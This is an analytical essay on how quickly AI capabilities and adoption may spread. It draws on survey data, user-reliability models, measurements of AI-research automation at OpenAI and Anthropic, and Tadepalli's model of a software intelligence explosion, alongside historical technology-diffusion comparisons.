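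Recent models could cross the human range much faster. About 95% of people fall within two standard deviations of the average, a range four standard deviations wide. Gemini's z-score on visual puzzles rose by 1.49 in one generation, and at that pace the score would cross that range in less than two years.

Even if the human range is narrow, takeoff could be gradual, because AI can reach that range at very different times on different tasks. Suppose AI's advantage over the average person grows by five human standard deviations a year on every task, and the standard deviation of that advantage across tasks is ten human standard deviations. AI would pass 95% of people on any one task in less than ten months, but it would take about five years to go from overtaking people on 10% of tasks to 90%.

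## AI adoption across firms, industries and countries

Tests show what AI can do when someone gives it a task. How much work AI takes over also depends on how many people use it, how often, and which tasks they trust it with.

The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share is over 60% in computing and publishing (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). It is 40.7% among businesses with at least 250 employees, compared with 21 to 24% in each size group below 50 (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

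Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% of their firms used AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, puts the share at nearly nine in ten. The Census figure gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with thousands, whereas about 600 of McKinsey's respondents worked for companies with at least $1 billion in revenue.

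### The pace so far

The threshold model can turn these changes into a rough forecast. The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in a little under eleven months. That is a move of 0.255 standard deviations along the bell curve, or 0.29 standard deviations a year. Going from 10% to 90% requires 2.56 standard deviations, which would take about nine years at that pace. The table repeats the calculation for large businesses and for employees. The employee figures come from the polling company Gallup. The earlier ones are in Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and the later ones are in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

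| Who uses AI | Early figure | Late figure | Years from 10% to 90% at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses | 17.3% (Nov 2025) | 24.6% (Oct 2026) | 9 |
| US businesses with 250 or more employees | about 30% (early 2026) | 40.7% (Oct 2026) | 6 |
| US employees, daily | 13% (Feb 2026) | 16% (Aug 2026) | 10 |
| US employees, a few times a week or more | 28% (Feb 2026) | 32% (Aug 2026) | 11 |
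| US employees, a few times a year or more | 50% (Feb 2026) | 53% (Aug 2026) | 17 |

This is slower than hybrid corn in Iowa, which took about four years, and much faster than electric motors in American factories, which took about 33. The estimates are loose, since rounding alone could put the figure for daily use anywhere from 7 to 15 years. They also rest on the assumptions that the pace stays constant and that every group of firms and workers will eventually adopt AI.

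A longer history doesn't help much, because in November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that adoption under the old wording rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. That corresponds to about eleven years from 10% to 90%, so adoption may have sped up slightly, but the two questions measure different things. The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 and now calls AI "Super Intelligence" in its questionnaire.

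Some industries are several years ahead of others in adopting AI. At the current pace, American businesses as a whole would take about three years to reach the 60% adoption rate already found in computing and publishing. Daily use among employees ranges from 44% in technology to 8% in the lowest industry Gallup lists, a gap equal to almost five years of growth at the current pace.

### First use and intensity of use

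All these figures count users, however little they use AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week.

Spending is far more uneven than adoption. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses payment records from customers of the finance company Ramp, who are not typical of American business. In October 2026, 56.8% of them paid for AI. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee per month, firms in the top tenth spent $801, and those in the top hundredth spent about $10,200, or 625 times the median. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. The median firm's spending rose by 6% that month. At that rate, the median firm would take about five and a half years to reach what the top tenth spends now. Use is growing faster than spending, because the average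 price of processing a given amount of text fell by 21% in the same month.

Few firms see much effect on their results. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some contribution to operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, even though 80% said it had made them more productive. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau that AI had not changed their number of employees over the previous six months. In Gallup's poll, only 14% of employees in organizations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Many firms seem to be at the stage of the cotton mills that gained almost nothing when they added electric motors but kept their steam engines.

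Large companies are adopting the more demanding uses of AI faster than smaller ones. Tinkoff and colleagues asked about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own. The share of large companies using agents beyond trials rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller companies doing so stayed at 22%.

AI use also varies widely between countries, even though ChatGPT reached almost all of them at once. In its September 2025 Economic Index, Anthropic found that people of working age in Singapore used its Claude models about 17 times as much as those in India, though people in some countries may prefer other products. Anthropic concluded that AI adoption, like that of twentieth-century technologies, was concentrated in a few places and tasks, but was happening faster. Use has since become a little less concentrated across tasks. The Decoder reports that the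 ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations on Anthropic's chat service in the three months to February 2026.

### Ability and use in the same occupations

People tend to use AI more in occupations where it can do more of the tasks, but they use it for fewer tasks than it could do. In its June Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared three measures for each occupation: the share of tasks a language model could do in theory, the share that Claude's users already do with it, and the share that workers say AI could do entirely on its own. The three tend to rise and fall together, but the theoretical share is the highest and the share done with Claude is the lowest. The workers were about 9,700 regular Claude users, who probably think more highly of AI than their colleagues do.

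Management and computing show how far AI's use can diverge from its ability. Computing jobs make up about 4% of American employment but roughly 30% of Claude's use, while management jobs make up 7% of employment but only 4% of use. Relative to the number of workers, people use Claude about 13 times as much for computing tasks as for management tasks. Yet models did about equally well at both in the tests by Mertens and colleagues. Those tests left out much of a manager's job, though, and programmers can check AI's work more easily by running the code.

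The product can matter as much as the model's ability. When people write a blog post with Claude's chat service, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session with Claude Code, which works more independently, has one human prompt. Anthropic finds that users hand over more decisions in Claude Code even when the same model runs both products. A better product could therefore increase use quickly without any improvement in the model.

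Anthropic also asked workers how much of their work they expected AI to be able to do a year later. Workers in every kind of occupation expected about the same increase, whether AI could already do a lot of their work or very little. If they are right, the share of work AI can do will rise at a similar speed in all occupations and the differences between them will persist, as the threshold model assumes.

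### Unevenness that users can't see

A person deciding whether to use AI needs to know how well it will do the task at hand, but usually knows only how good it is on average. The economist Joshua Gans built a model of this problem. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, places tasks along a line, with the AI knowing the right answer at scattered points. Between two known points it has to interpolate. If the points are a distance X apart and the task lies a distance d from one of them, the expected squared error is d(X − d)/X, which is largest halfway between them. A user gains

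1 − error/q

from relying on the AI, where q is the amount of error that would cancel the benefit. It is high where mistakes are easy to correct and low where they are dangerous.

An average can make the AI look safer than it is. Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the span they are on averages 6.8 meters. Similarly, a test with one question per topic gives too little weight to the large areas where the AI knows little.

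Suppose the known points fall at random, with an average of λ per unit of length. The average error on a random task is then 1/(3λ). Users who can't tell good tasks from bad ones adopt the AI only if

q ≥ 1/(3λ)

and then use it for everything. If the same number of points were evenly spaced, the average error would be half as large, so half as many points would be enough. If AI's coverage doubles every year, unevenness of this kind delays adoption by one year.

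This delay, like a switching cost that everyone shares, doesn't lengthen the transition. Differences in q lengthen it because, when coverage doubles every year, a user who can tolerate only an eighth as much error adopts three years later.

The pattern would be completely different for a user who could see the expected error in advance. That user would use AI for every task where the error was below q, and for no others. The following table applies Gans's formulas to two users with the same q, again with coverage doubling every year.

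| Year | Coverage, as a multiple of the adoption threshold | Tasks given to AI by a user who knows only the average | Tasks given to AI by a user who can see the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0% | 9% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0% | 18% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 1 | 100% | 61% |
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 88% |
| 5 | 4 | 100% | 99% |

The informed user starts early and hands over work gradually. The uninformed user hands over nothing for three years and then everything at once, including 39% of tasks that would be better done without the AI. Unevenness therefore makes adoption gradual only if users can see it, and otherwise makes each user's switch late and abrupt.

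Real users are somewhere in between, because they learn from experience. The Decoder reports that people who have used Claude for longer get better results, although keen users may have been better at it from the start. But Gans points out that someone who stops using AI for a task after it fails gets no further evidence about that task, and may not notice when a newer model can do it. Many AI abilities could go unused this way, and people could then adopt them quickly after seeing a colleague succeed or watching a clear demonstration.

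### Consultants and programmers

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) provides the best-known evidence that professionals misjudge where AI is reliable. It reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some using GPT-4 and others working without AI. On one set of tasks that suited the model, such as proposing and marketing a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, finished them 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher.

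The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, and the right answer depended on details in interview notes that seemed to contradict a spreadsheet. About 84% of those without GPT-4 got it right. Accuracy was 19 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4, and lowest in a group that had also been trained to use it. The training gave general advice on writing prompts, and the consultants evidently didn't learn from it when to distrust GPT-4's answer.

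This supports Gans's assumption that users can't see the unevenness, and the wrong answers resemble mistakes on the 39% of tasks that his uninformed user should have done without AI. It doesn't show that hidden unevenness delays adoption, because the researchers gave the consultants the AI. It also doesn't show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately designed the task to produce them.

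Later studies found similar misjudgments. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well and could use AI tools on a randomly chosen half. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many programmers didn't want to work without AI, and METR thought the tools were probably saving time by then. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in making decisions, while there tended to be gains in creating content.

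### Decades of diffusion, or a way around slow adopters

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Better methods can arrive within months, but adoption requires people and organizations to change how they work, as factory owners did with electric motors. Where mistakes are dangerous, developers also have to learn from real use and expand that use gradually, as with self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to claims of record-breaking adoption by looking at how much people use AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only about 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

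The newer figures on hours and profits fit this view well. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also expect modest change, predicting that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. But these executives mostly use AI for an hour or two a week, and Gans's model gives a reason to expect them to miss improvements in tasks they have stopped trying with AI.

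Health care is heavily regulated, yet the share of health care businesses using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in less than a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, according to Kent Applied's figures. But a clinic that uses AI only to write letters counts as a user, so the figures are weak evidence of AI use in diagnosis or treatment.

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that slow firms may not set the pace of adoption. A new company can organize itself around AI from the start, as new cotton mills did with electricity, and take customers from older ones. Yotzov and colleagues find more AI use in younger firms. Suppose the ratio of output from companies built around AI to output from the rest of their industry doubles each year. Their share of the industry's output then rises from 10% to 90% in a little over six years, even if no older firm ever adopts AI. If the ratio grows by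 20% a year instead, the same change takes 24 years. The pace then depends on how fast the new companies can grow. Licensing rules, long contracts and the need to win customers' trust all limit that growth.

Customers can also bypass a slow supplier by using AI to do the work themselves. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying some software because AI tools let them build it.

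AI companies can put new models to work soonest because they don't have to wait for customers to adopt them. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). But AI companies still depend on outside customers for revenue. Kharazian estimates that, among Ramp's customers, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and total AI spending by Ramp's customers grew by only 1.65% in October. If use doesn't spread beyond that small group of businesses, AI companies may find it harder to pay for the next models.

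## The automation of AI research

A laboratory that trains a better model can use it almost immediately to help build the next one. If this speeds up research, AI's average advantage starts to grow faster everywhere, including at work nobody has begun to automate. The pace of takeoff could then depend mostly on how uneven AI's abilities are within AI research, a small industry, and much less on how uneven they are across the economy.

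Suppose AI's advantage has a standard deviation of 1 across tasks in the economy, and its average grows by 0.25 a year. AI would take about 10 years to go from having an advantage in 10% of tasks to having one in 90%. If automated research raises the growth rate to 2.5 a year just as AI reaches 10%, getting to 90% would take about a year, even though the tasks are as uneven as before. That would be a takeoff in what AI can do, but hospitals or law firms might still need much longer to change how they work.

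In the extreme case, AI progress keeps accelerating by itself while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

### Davidson's gap

In Davidson's 2023 model, an early attempt to quantify this, takeoff lasts as long as developers take to cross the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do them all. If that gap were 1,000-fold instead of his best guess of 10,000-fold, takeoff would be 1.4 years shorter if effective compute grew fivefold a year, but only half a year shorter if it grew a hundredfold. The model also assumes that AI helps with AI research, so developers cross the last part of the gap faster than the first.

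The far end of the gap is very difficult to estimate because it depends entirely on the hardest task. In 2023, Davidson had to guess at it from benchmarks and comparisons with the human brain. Since then, laboratories have given AI enough research work to report which parts it does well.

### What agents do at OpenAI and Anthropic

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorts the output of OpenAI's coding agents into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analyzing them and communicating the results. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were doing more of everything, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, and one team stopped holding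 them to work on other improvements. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output.

AI use at OpenAI is growing fast. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October the figure was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is two doublings in about two months, consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which fitted trends to the company's data. But spending measures how long agents run, and they may run for a long time without producing anything useful.

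Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often agents finished a delegated task without help. The table gives these estimates as The Rundown AI reports them. The last column gives the gain in log-odds, the scale on which METR's tests showed a gain of about 2.0 a year.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 | Log-odds gained per year |
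|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.8 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.2 |

So agents are improving at OpenAI's own work about as fast as at METR's test tasks, and five or six times as fast as Mertens and colleagues found for office tasks. At this pace, success rates would rise from 10% to 90% in two to two and a half years. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the gain may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

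Agents are much better at some kinds of research work than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The gap is 2.4 in log-odds. If agents improve at both kinds of work as fast as they did at the two-to-four-hour tasks, they will reach 79% on inference code about 16 months after they reached it on training-run checks.

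A gap of 16 months would not make takeoff gradual, but success rates cover only the work that researchers choose to delegate. They rarely delegate planning, and agents may be further behind there. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgment. When asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

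Anthropic tried to measure automation across all of its research, delegated or not. Its staff sorted the work of developing models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI had automated it, with Claude supplying some of the ratings. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that the company published only totals, so outsiders can't calculate how much automation varies across the categories.

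Two data points allow very different forecasts. If the share of the work that Claude leads follows the bell curve of the threshold model, it will reach 90% by about March 2027. If the share that people lead keeps shrinking by the same proportion every month, Claude won't reach 90% until early 2030. The first forecast assumes that most categories are close to average difficulty, so that Claude takes the lead in most of them in quick succession. The second allows for a long tail of hard categories. The ratings for the 378 categories would help to decide between the two forecasts.

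### Is research getting faster?

Having an agent do a quarter of the work does not necessarily speed up research by a quarter. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the overall effect, and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had historically (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, so without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the historical rate.

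Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. The estimate also concerns well-defined tasks, which are the easiest for AI to improve at.

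### Two ways for an explosion to fail

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, asks whether this kind of acceleration could sustain itself. Tadepalli divides research into tasks that depend on one another, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. Many earlier models instead add up human and AI research as if enough weak researchers could always replace a brilliant one.

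In this model, AI can improve in both capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli treats one excellent result as equivalent to several adequate ones.

Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, L the number of human researchers, and X the amount of AI labor, measured in human researchers. How easily one task can make up for another depends on a number σ, the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0 the tasks have to go together in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe. With σ = 0.5, research output is

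R = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L)

as long as there is enough AI labor to keep people out of the automated tasks. If there isn't, people help with those tasks as well and output is simply L + X. The table sets L to 1, so that people working alone produce 1.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 1 AI worker per person | 10 per person | 100 per person | 1,000 per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
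| 90% | 2 | 11 | 55 | 93 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 | 101 | 926 |

When half the tasks are automated, going from ten AI workers per person to a thousand hardly helps, because people still have to do the other half. Automating more tasks adds nothing if there is only one AI worker per person, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

More research doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the easy ideas go first. Tadepalli writes the growth of AI technology A as

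dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. A 1% improvement in technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Progress accelerates without limit only if both

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

The first inequality is the efficiency condition. If it fails, AI labor grows too slowly to keep up with ideas getting harder to find. The second is the capability condition. If it fails, the tasks that still need humans hold back the rest, much as cultivating corn kept horses on farms that already had a tractor.

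### Estimating the two conditions

Nobody can observe η, μ or β directly, but Tadepalli shows that ratios of growth rates are enough. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate by that of research staff. He estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold, and research staff by 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. The ratio is 1.07, just above the 1 that an explosion requires. At that ratio, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to supply the research for the next doubling.

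The capability condition requires an estimate of how quickly the human share of research is shrinking. Tadepalli derives this from METR's time horizons, assuming that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The estimate also depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that above four hours, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T follows a Pareto distribution, falling in proportion to T^(−k). A higher tail index k means that long tasks make up less of the work.

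Under this assumption, k measures spread, because the natural logarithm of task length has a standard deviation of 1/k when tasks longer than four hours are weighted by the hours spent on them. Each doubling of the horizon automates the same share of the remaining work, 1 − 2^(−k). The time from 10% to 90% automation of this work is 2.2 · s / v, where s = 1/k is the spread and v is the growth rate of the horizon. The threshold model gave 2.56 instead of 2.2 because it used a bell curve.

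Tadepalli's best estimate of k is 1.31, with a range of 0.52 to 1.87. He uses the trend from 2023 to the start of 2026, in which horizons doubled every 131 days, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Only the software part would continue in a pure software explosion. The table shows the consequences for the work in tasks longer than four hours.

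| k | Standard deviation of task length, in doublings | Remaining work automated by each doubling | Years from 10% to 90% | The same with computing power fixed | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 2.8 | 30% | 2.2 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 1.31 | 1.1 | 60% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 1.87 | 0.8 | 73% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 4.9 |

The capability ratio in the last column has to exceed 1 for an explosion. With k at 1.31 it is

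(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

where 1.93 is the growth rate of the horizon per year and 0.61 is Tadepalli's estimate of σ.

### Why the spread hardly affects the result

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain number from a range of published or plausible values. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of simulations. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose.

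Learning the exact value of k would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. With the other numbers at their best estimates, the capability ratio is so far above 1 that it would drop below 1 only if k were less than about 0.38, meaning that each doubling of the horizon automated less than 23% of the remaining work. A wide spread still slows the automation of research. Going from 10% to 90% automation takes 3.6 times as long at the lowest value of k in the table as at the highest. The spread therefore strongly affects how long the transition takes, but it is a poor predictor of whether an explosion follows.

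Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli combined four estimates of this rate, which differ widely. One, based on the price of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science after adjusting for better hardware, implies growth of 1.17 a year. Another, based on which algorithmic improvements help regardless of a model's size, implies 0.09. Dividing these by the growth of research staff gives efficiency ratios of 1.36 and 0.10, so whether an explosion is likely depends largely on which estimate is right.

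An explosion in this technical sense might also look gradual. With a ratio of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate of technology by only about 5%. Doubling that growth rate would take some 14 doublings of cumulative research, or a 20,000-fold increase. At the top of Tadepalli's 95% interval, where the lower of the two ratios is 2.2, a single doubling of research more than doubles the growth rate. A takeoff would be abrupt if it satisfied both conditions easily, but if it barely satisfied them, it would be hard to distinguish from the steady exponential progress of recent years.

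If the efficiency ratio is 0.95, progress eventually slows, but AI may already have automated most research by then.

### Where the assumptions matter

The assumption of a sharp cutoff at the time horizon is the easiest to test, and it doesn't fit the laboratories' figures. Tadepalli estimates that 74% of working hours are spent on tasks longer than four hours. Extending his curve puts only about 4% in tasks longer than a 40-hour week. Recent models can finish week-long tasks in METR's tests, so with a sharp cutoff they should be able to do about 96% of AI research. Yet OpenAI's agents, working without help, failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they received.

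Tadepalli uses only the speed at which the human share shrinks, so his result could still hold if the level of that share is wrong. But the speed also looks doubtful. His numbers imply that the human share falls by about 92% a year while computing power is still growing. At Anthropic, the share of work that people lead fell from about 99% to 74% in six months, or 44% a year if the pace is constant. This comparison is probably too harsh on his estimate, since automation usually starts slowly and Anthropic counts the work Claude actually leads, which may be less than it could lead.

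Suppose instead that AI fails at some tasks of every length and people have to do those. Once AI usually succeeds, its failure rate falls about as fast as its odds of failure. If AI improves at the pace seen in OpenAI's two delegated-task categories, and software again accounts for 46% of the gain, the capability ratio would be between 2.5 and 3.0, close to Tadepalli's figure. At the slow pace that Mertens and colleagues measured on office tasks, the ratio would be about 0.5, and capability would become the tighter limit. Tadepalli's result therefore seems to hold for the kind of research that laboratories already delegate to AI, but it is less certain for planning and judgment, where nobody has published a comparable trend.

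The estimate of k rests on only 96 tasks in METR's tests, of which 15 took people longer than four hours and none longer than 18.5. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more. Tadepalli gets a k of 1.31 when he fits the curve to tasks above four hours, but 0.73 above two hours and 0.52 above one. If the curve really were a Pareto distribution, these figures should be about the same. Test designers avoid tasks that take months because paying people to do them is expensive, but real research has plenty of them. Leaving them out makes long tasks look rarer than they are, which makes k too high.

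Even a correct estimate may not hold later. A fixed k means that each doubling of the horizon removes the same share of the remaining work, down to the last fraction of a percent. But some of that work may not get easier as horizons grow. For example, choosing between two research directions may take ten minutes, but an AI that can program for a month won't necessarily choose well.

The most serious omission from Tadepalli's model is probably experiments. The model uses computing power only to run AI researchers, but real researchers also need it to train models and test ideas. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips would spend much of their time waiting. Tadepalli cites estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu of how well research labor can replace computing power. Labor was a good substitute (an elasticity of 2.58) when they counted all research computing, but no substitute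 at all when they counted only experiments at the scale of the leading models. One rough way to include experiments is to count the computing power they use as a research input. That raises the growth of inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year and lowers the efficiency ratio from 1.07 to 0.80, which is too low for an explosion.

OpenAI's experience this summer suggests that computing power is already scarce. In August, security restrictions cut the computing power going to its newest class of models by 59% within a week. Researchers working on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so they evidently had experiments waiting. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

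Some of the model's omissions make an explosion look less likely than it is. Tadepalli treats an AI with far better judgment than any person about research directions as merely more efficient at choosing them, so he leaves out the possibility that superhuman judgment drives the acceleration. In the model, people also keep some share of the tasks at every level of technology, so it can't describe what happens once AI does all the research.

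### Growth held back by weak links

The mathematics comes from economists who used it to argue against an explosion. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat the economy as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another. As machines get better at some tasks, the output of those tasks becomes cheap and plentiful, and a growing share of spending goes to whatever people still do. This is a version of an effect the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s, in which work whose productivity grows slowly, such as nursing, takes up a growing share of costs.

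In this framework, steady automation need not lead to explosive growth. With σ = 0.5, automating 5% of the remaining human tasks each year raises the economy's maximum output by about 11% a year. That is very fast by historical standards, but the rate stays the same however good the machines get. Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), likewise expect automation to speed up growth only slowly, because output depends on "weak links", the tasks where productivity improves least.

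Tadepalli accepts the weak-links argument and still finds that an explosion is possible. In his model, the share of tasks that are automated depends on the level of AI technology, so faster AI research also speeds up the automation of the remaining human tasks. Aghion and his colleagues assume a fixed rate of automation and get steady growth. They therefore disagree largely about whether automating research causes the hard tasks to be automated sooner. In the economy as a whole, many of those tasks are physical, and better AI software may do little to automate them without better robots. AI research has fewer physical tasks, although it depends on people who build and run data centers.

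Research can also speed up greatly before a weak link limits it. Suppose each of OpenAI's six phases of research takes an equal share of the work, and AI can do unlimited amounts of every phase except deciding what to work on. If the phases must be combined in fixed proportions, research can speed up at most sixfold. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the limit is about 99-fold. Either speedup could produce an abrupt takeoff without an explosion in the technical sense. No one has measured σ for AI research, and Tadepalli's value comes from models of the wider economy.

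Thomas Kwa of METR uses similar reasoning to question how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers. If programmers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work can't be skipped or replaced, then even instant coding could at most double their output. Kwa presents this as a personal view, and colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

### Ord's doubts

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a different difficulty, the cost of running advanced AI. In his 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he observes that recent models owe much of their improvement to thinking longer about each question, which makes every answer more expensive. The first AI that can do a researcher's job might therefore cost more than the researcher, and a laboratory could run relatively few copies of it. In the usual account of an explosion, the laboratory can immediately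 run hundreds of thousands of copies, because training a model takes far more computing power than using it.

In Tadepalli's model, a laboratory that has the equivalent of 100 AI workers per person and can automate 90% of its tasks produces 55 times as much research as its people would alone. If a new AI model raises the automated share to 99% but uses ten times as much computing power on every task, the laboratory has only ten AI workers per person, and its output falls to 11 times what its people would produce alone. The laboratory would produce more by keeping the old AI model for the tasks that model can do and using the new one only for the rest.

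Laboratories can also make the expensive model cheaper by having it think at length about many problems and then training another model to give the same answers quickly. Ord thinks that repeating this process could even lead to very rapid progress, as it did when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go, but he doubts whether it works as well for open-ended research as for a game with a clear winner.

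Ord has also proposed that an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time that a task requires, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. On this assumption, an AI that succeeds half the time at week-long tasks succeeds 99% of the time only at tasks of about 35 minutes. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, reaching 99% on week-long tasks would take another 22 months. A laboratory can rerun the agent when mistakes are easy to spot, but it has good reason to wait for higher reliability when a subtle error could spoil a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

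## What carries over from older technologies to AI

Hybrid corn displaced ordinary seed in Iowa in about four years, while AT&T took almost sixty years to convert all its telephone exchanges. The table compares the older cases with AI. "Measured" means someone observed how the advantage, or something closely tied to it, differed between settings. "Inferred" means the only evidence that the advantage differed is that some settings adopted later than others.

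| Case | What varied | Spread | Speed of advantage | Main switching cost | Time to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, Iowa | Farms and districts | Measured roughly: 2 percentage points of yield between districts | 0.8 points a year | New seed every year | 4 years from 10% to 90% |
| Hybrid corn, Iowa and Alabama | Climate, pests, size of market | Inferred | Unknown | Breeding a local hybrid | Alabama started 12 years after Iowa |
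| Hybrid maize, Kenya | Yield gains and seed costs | Measured for farmers who switched, modeled for the rest | Unknown | Obtaining the seed | Unfinished after decades |
| Tractors, Midwest | Tasks and crops | Measured: early tractors could do 77% of operations for grain, 38% for row crops | Quality doubled in under 35 years | Keeping horses for the remaining jobs | A fifth of farms still had horses after 37 years |
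| Factory motors | Age and layout of plants | Inferred | Unknown | A new factory layout | 33 years from 10% to 90% |
| Telephone exchanges | Size of exchange | Measured by city population | Break-even size halved every 4 years | New numbering, billing and equipment | 59 years |
| Telephones and personal computers, by country | Wages, infrastructure, policy | Inferred | Unknown | Networks, skills | 88 and 6 years from 10% to 90% of countries |
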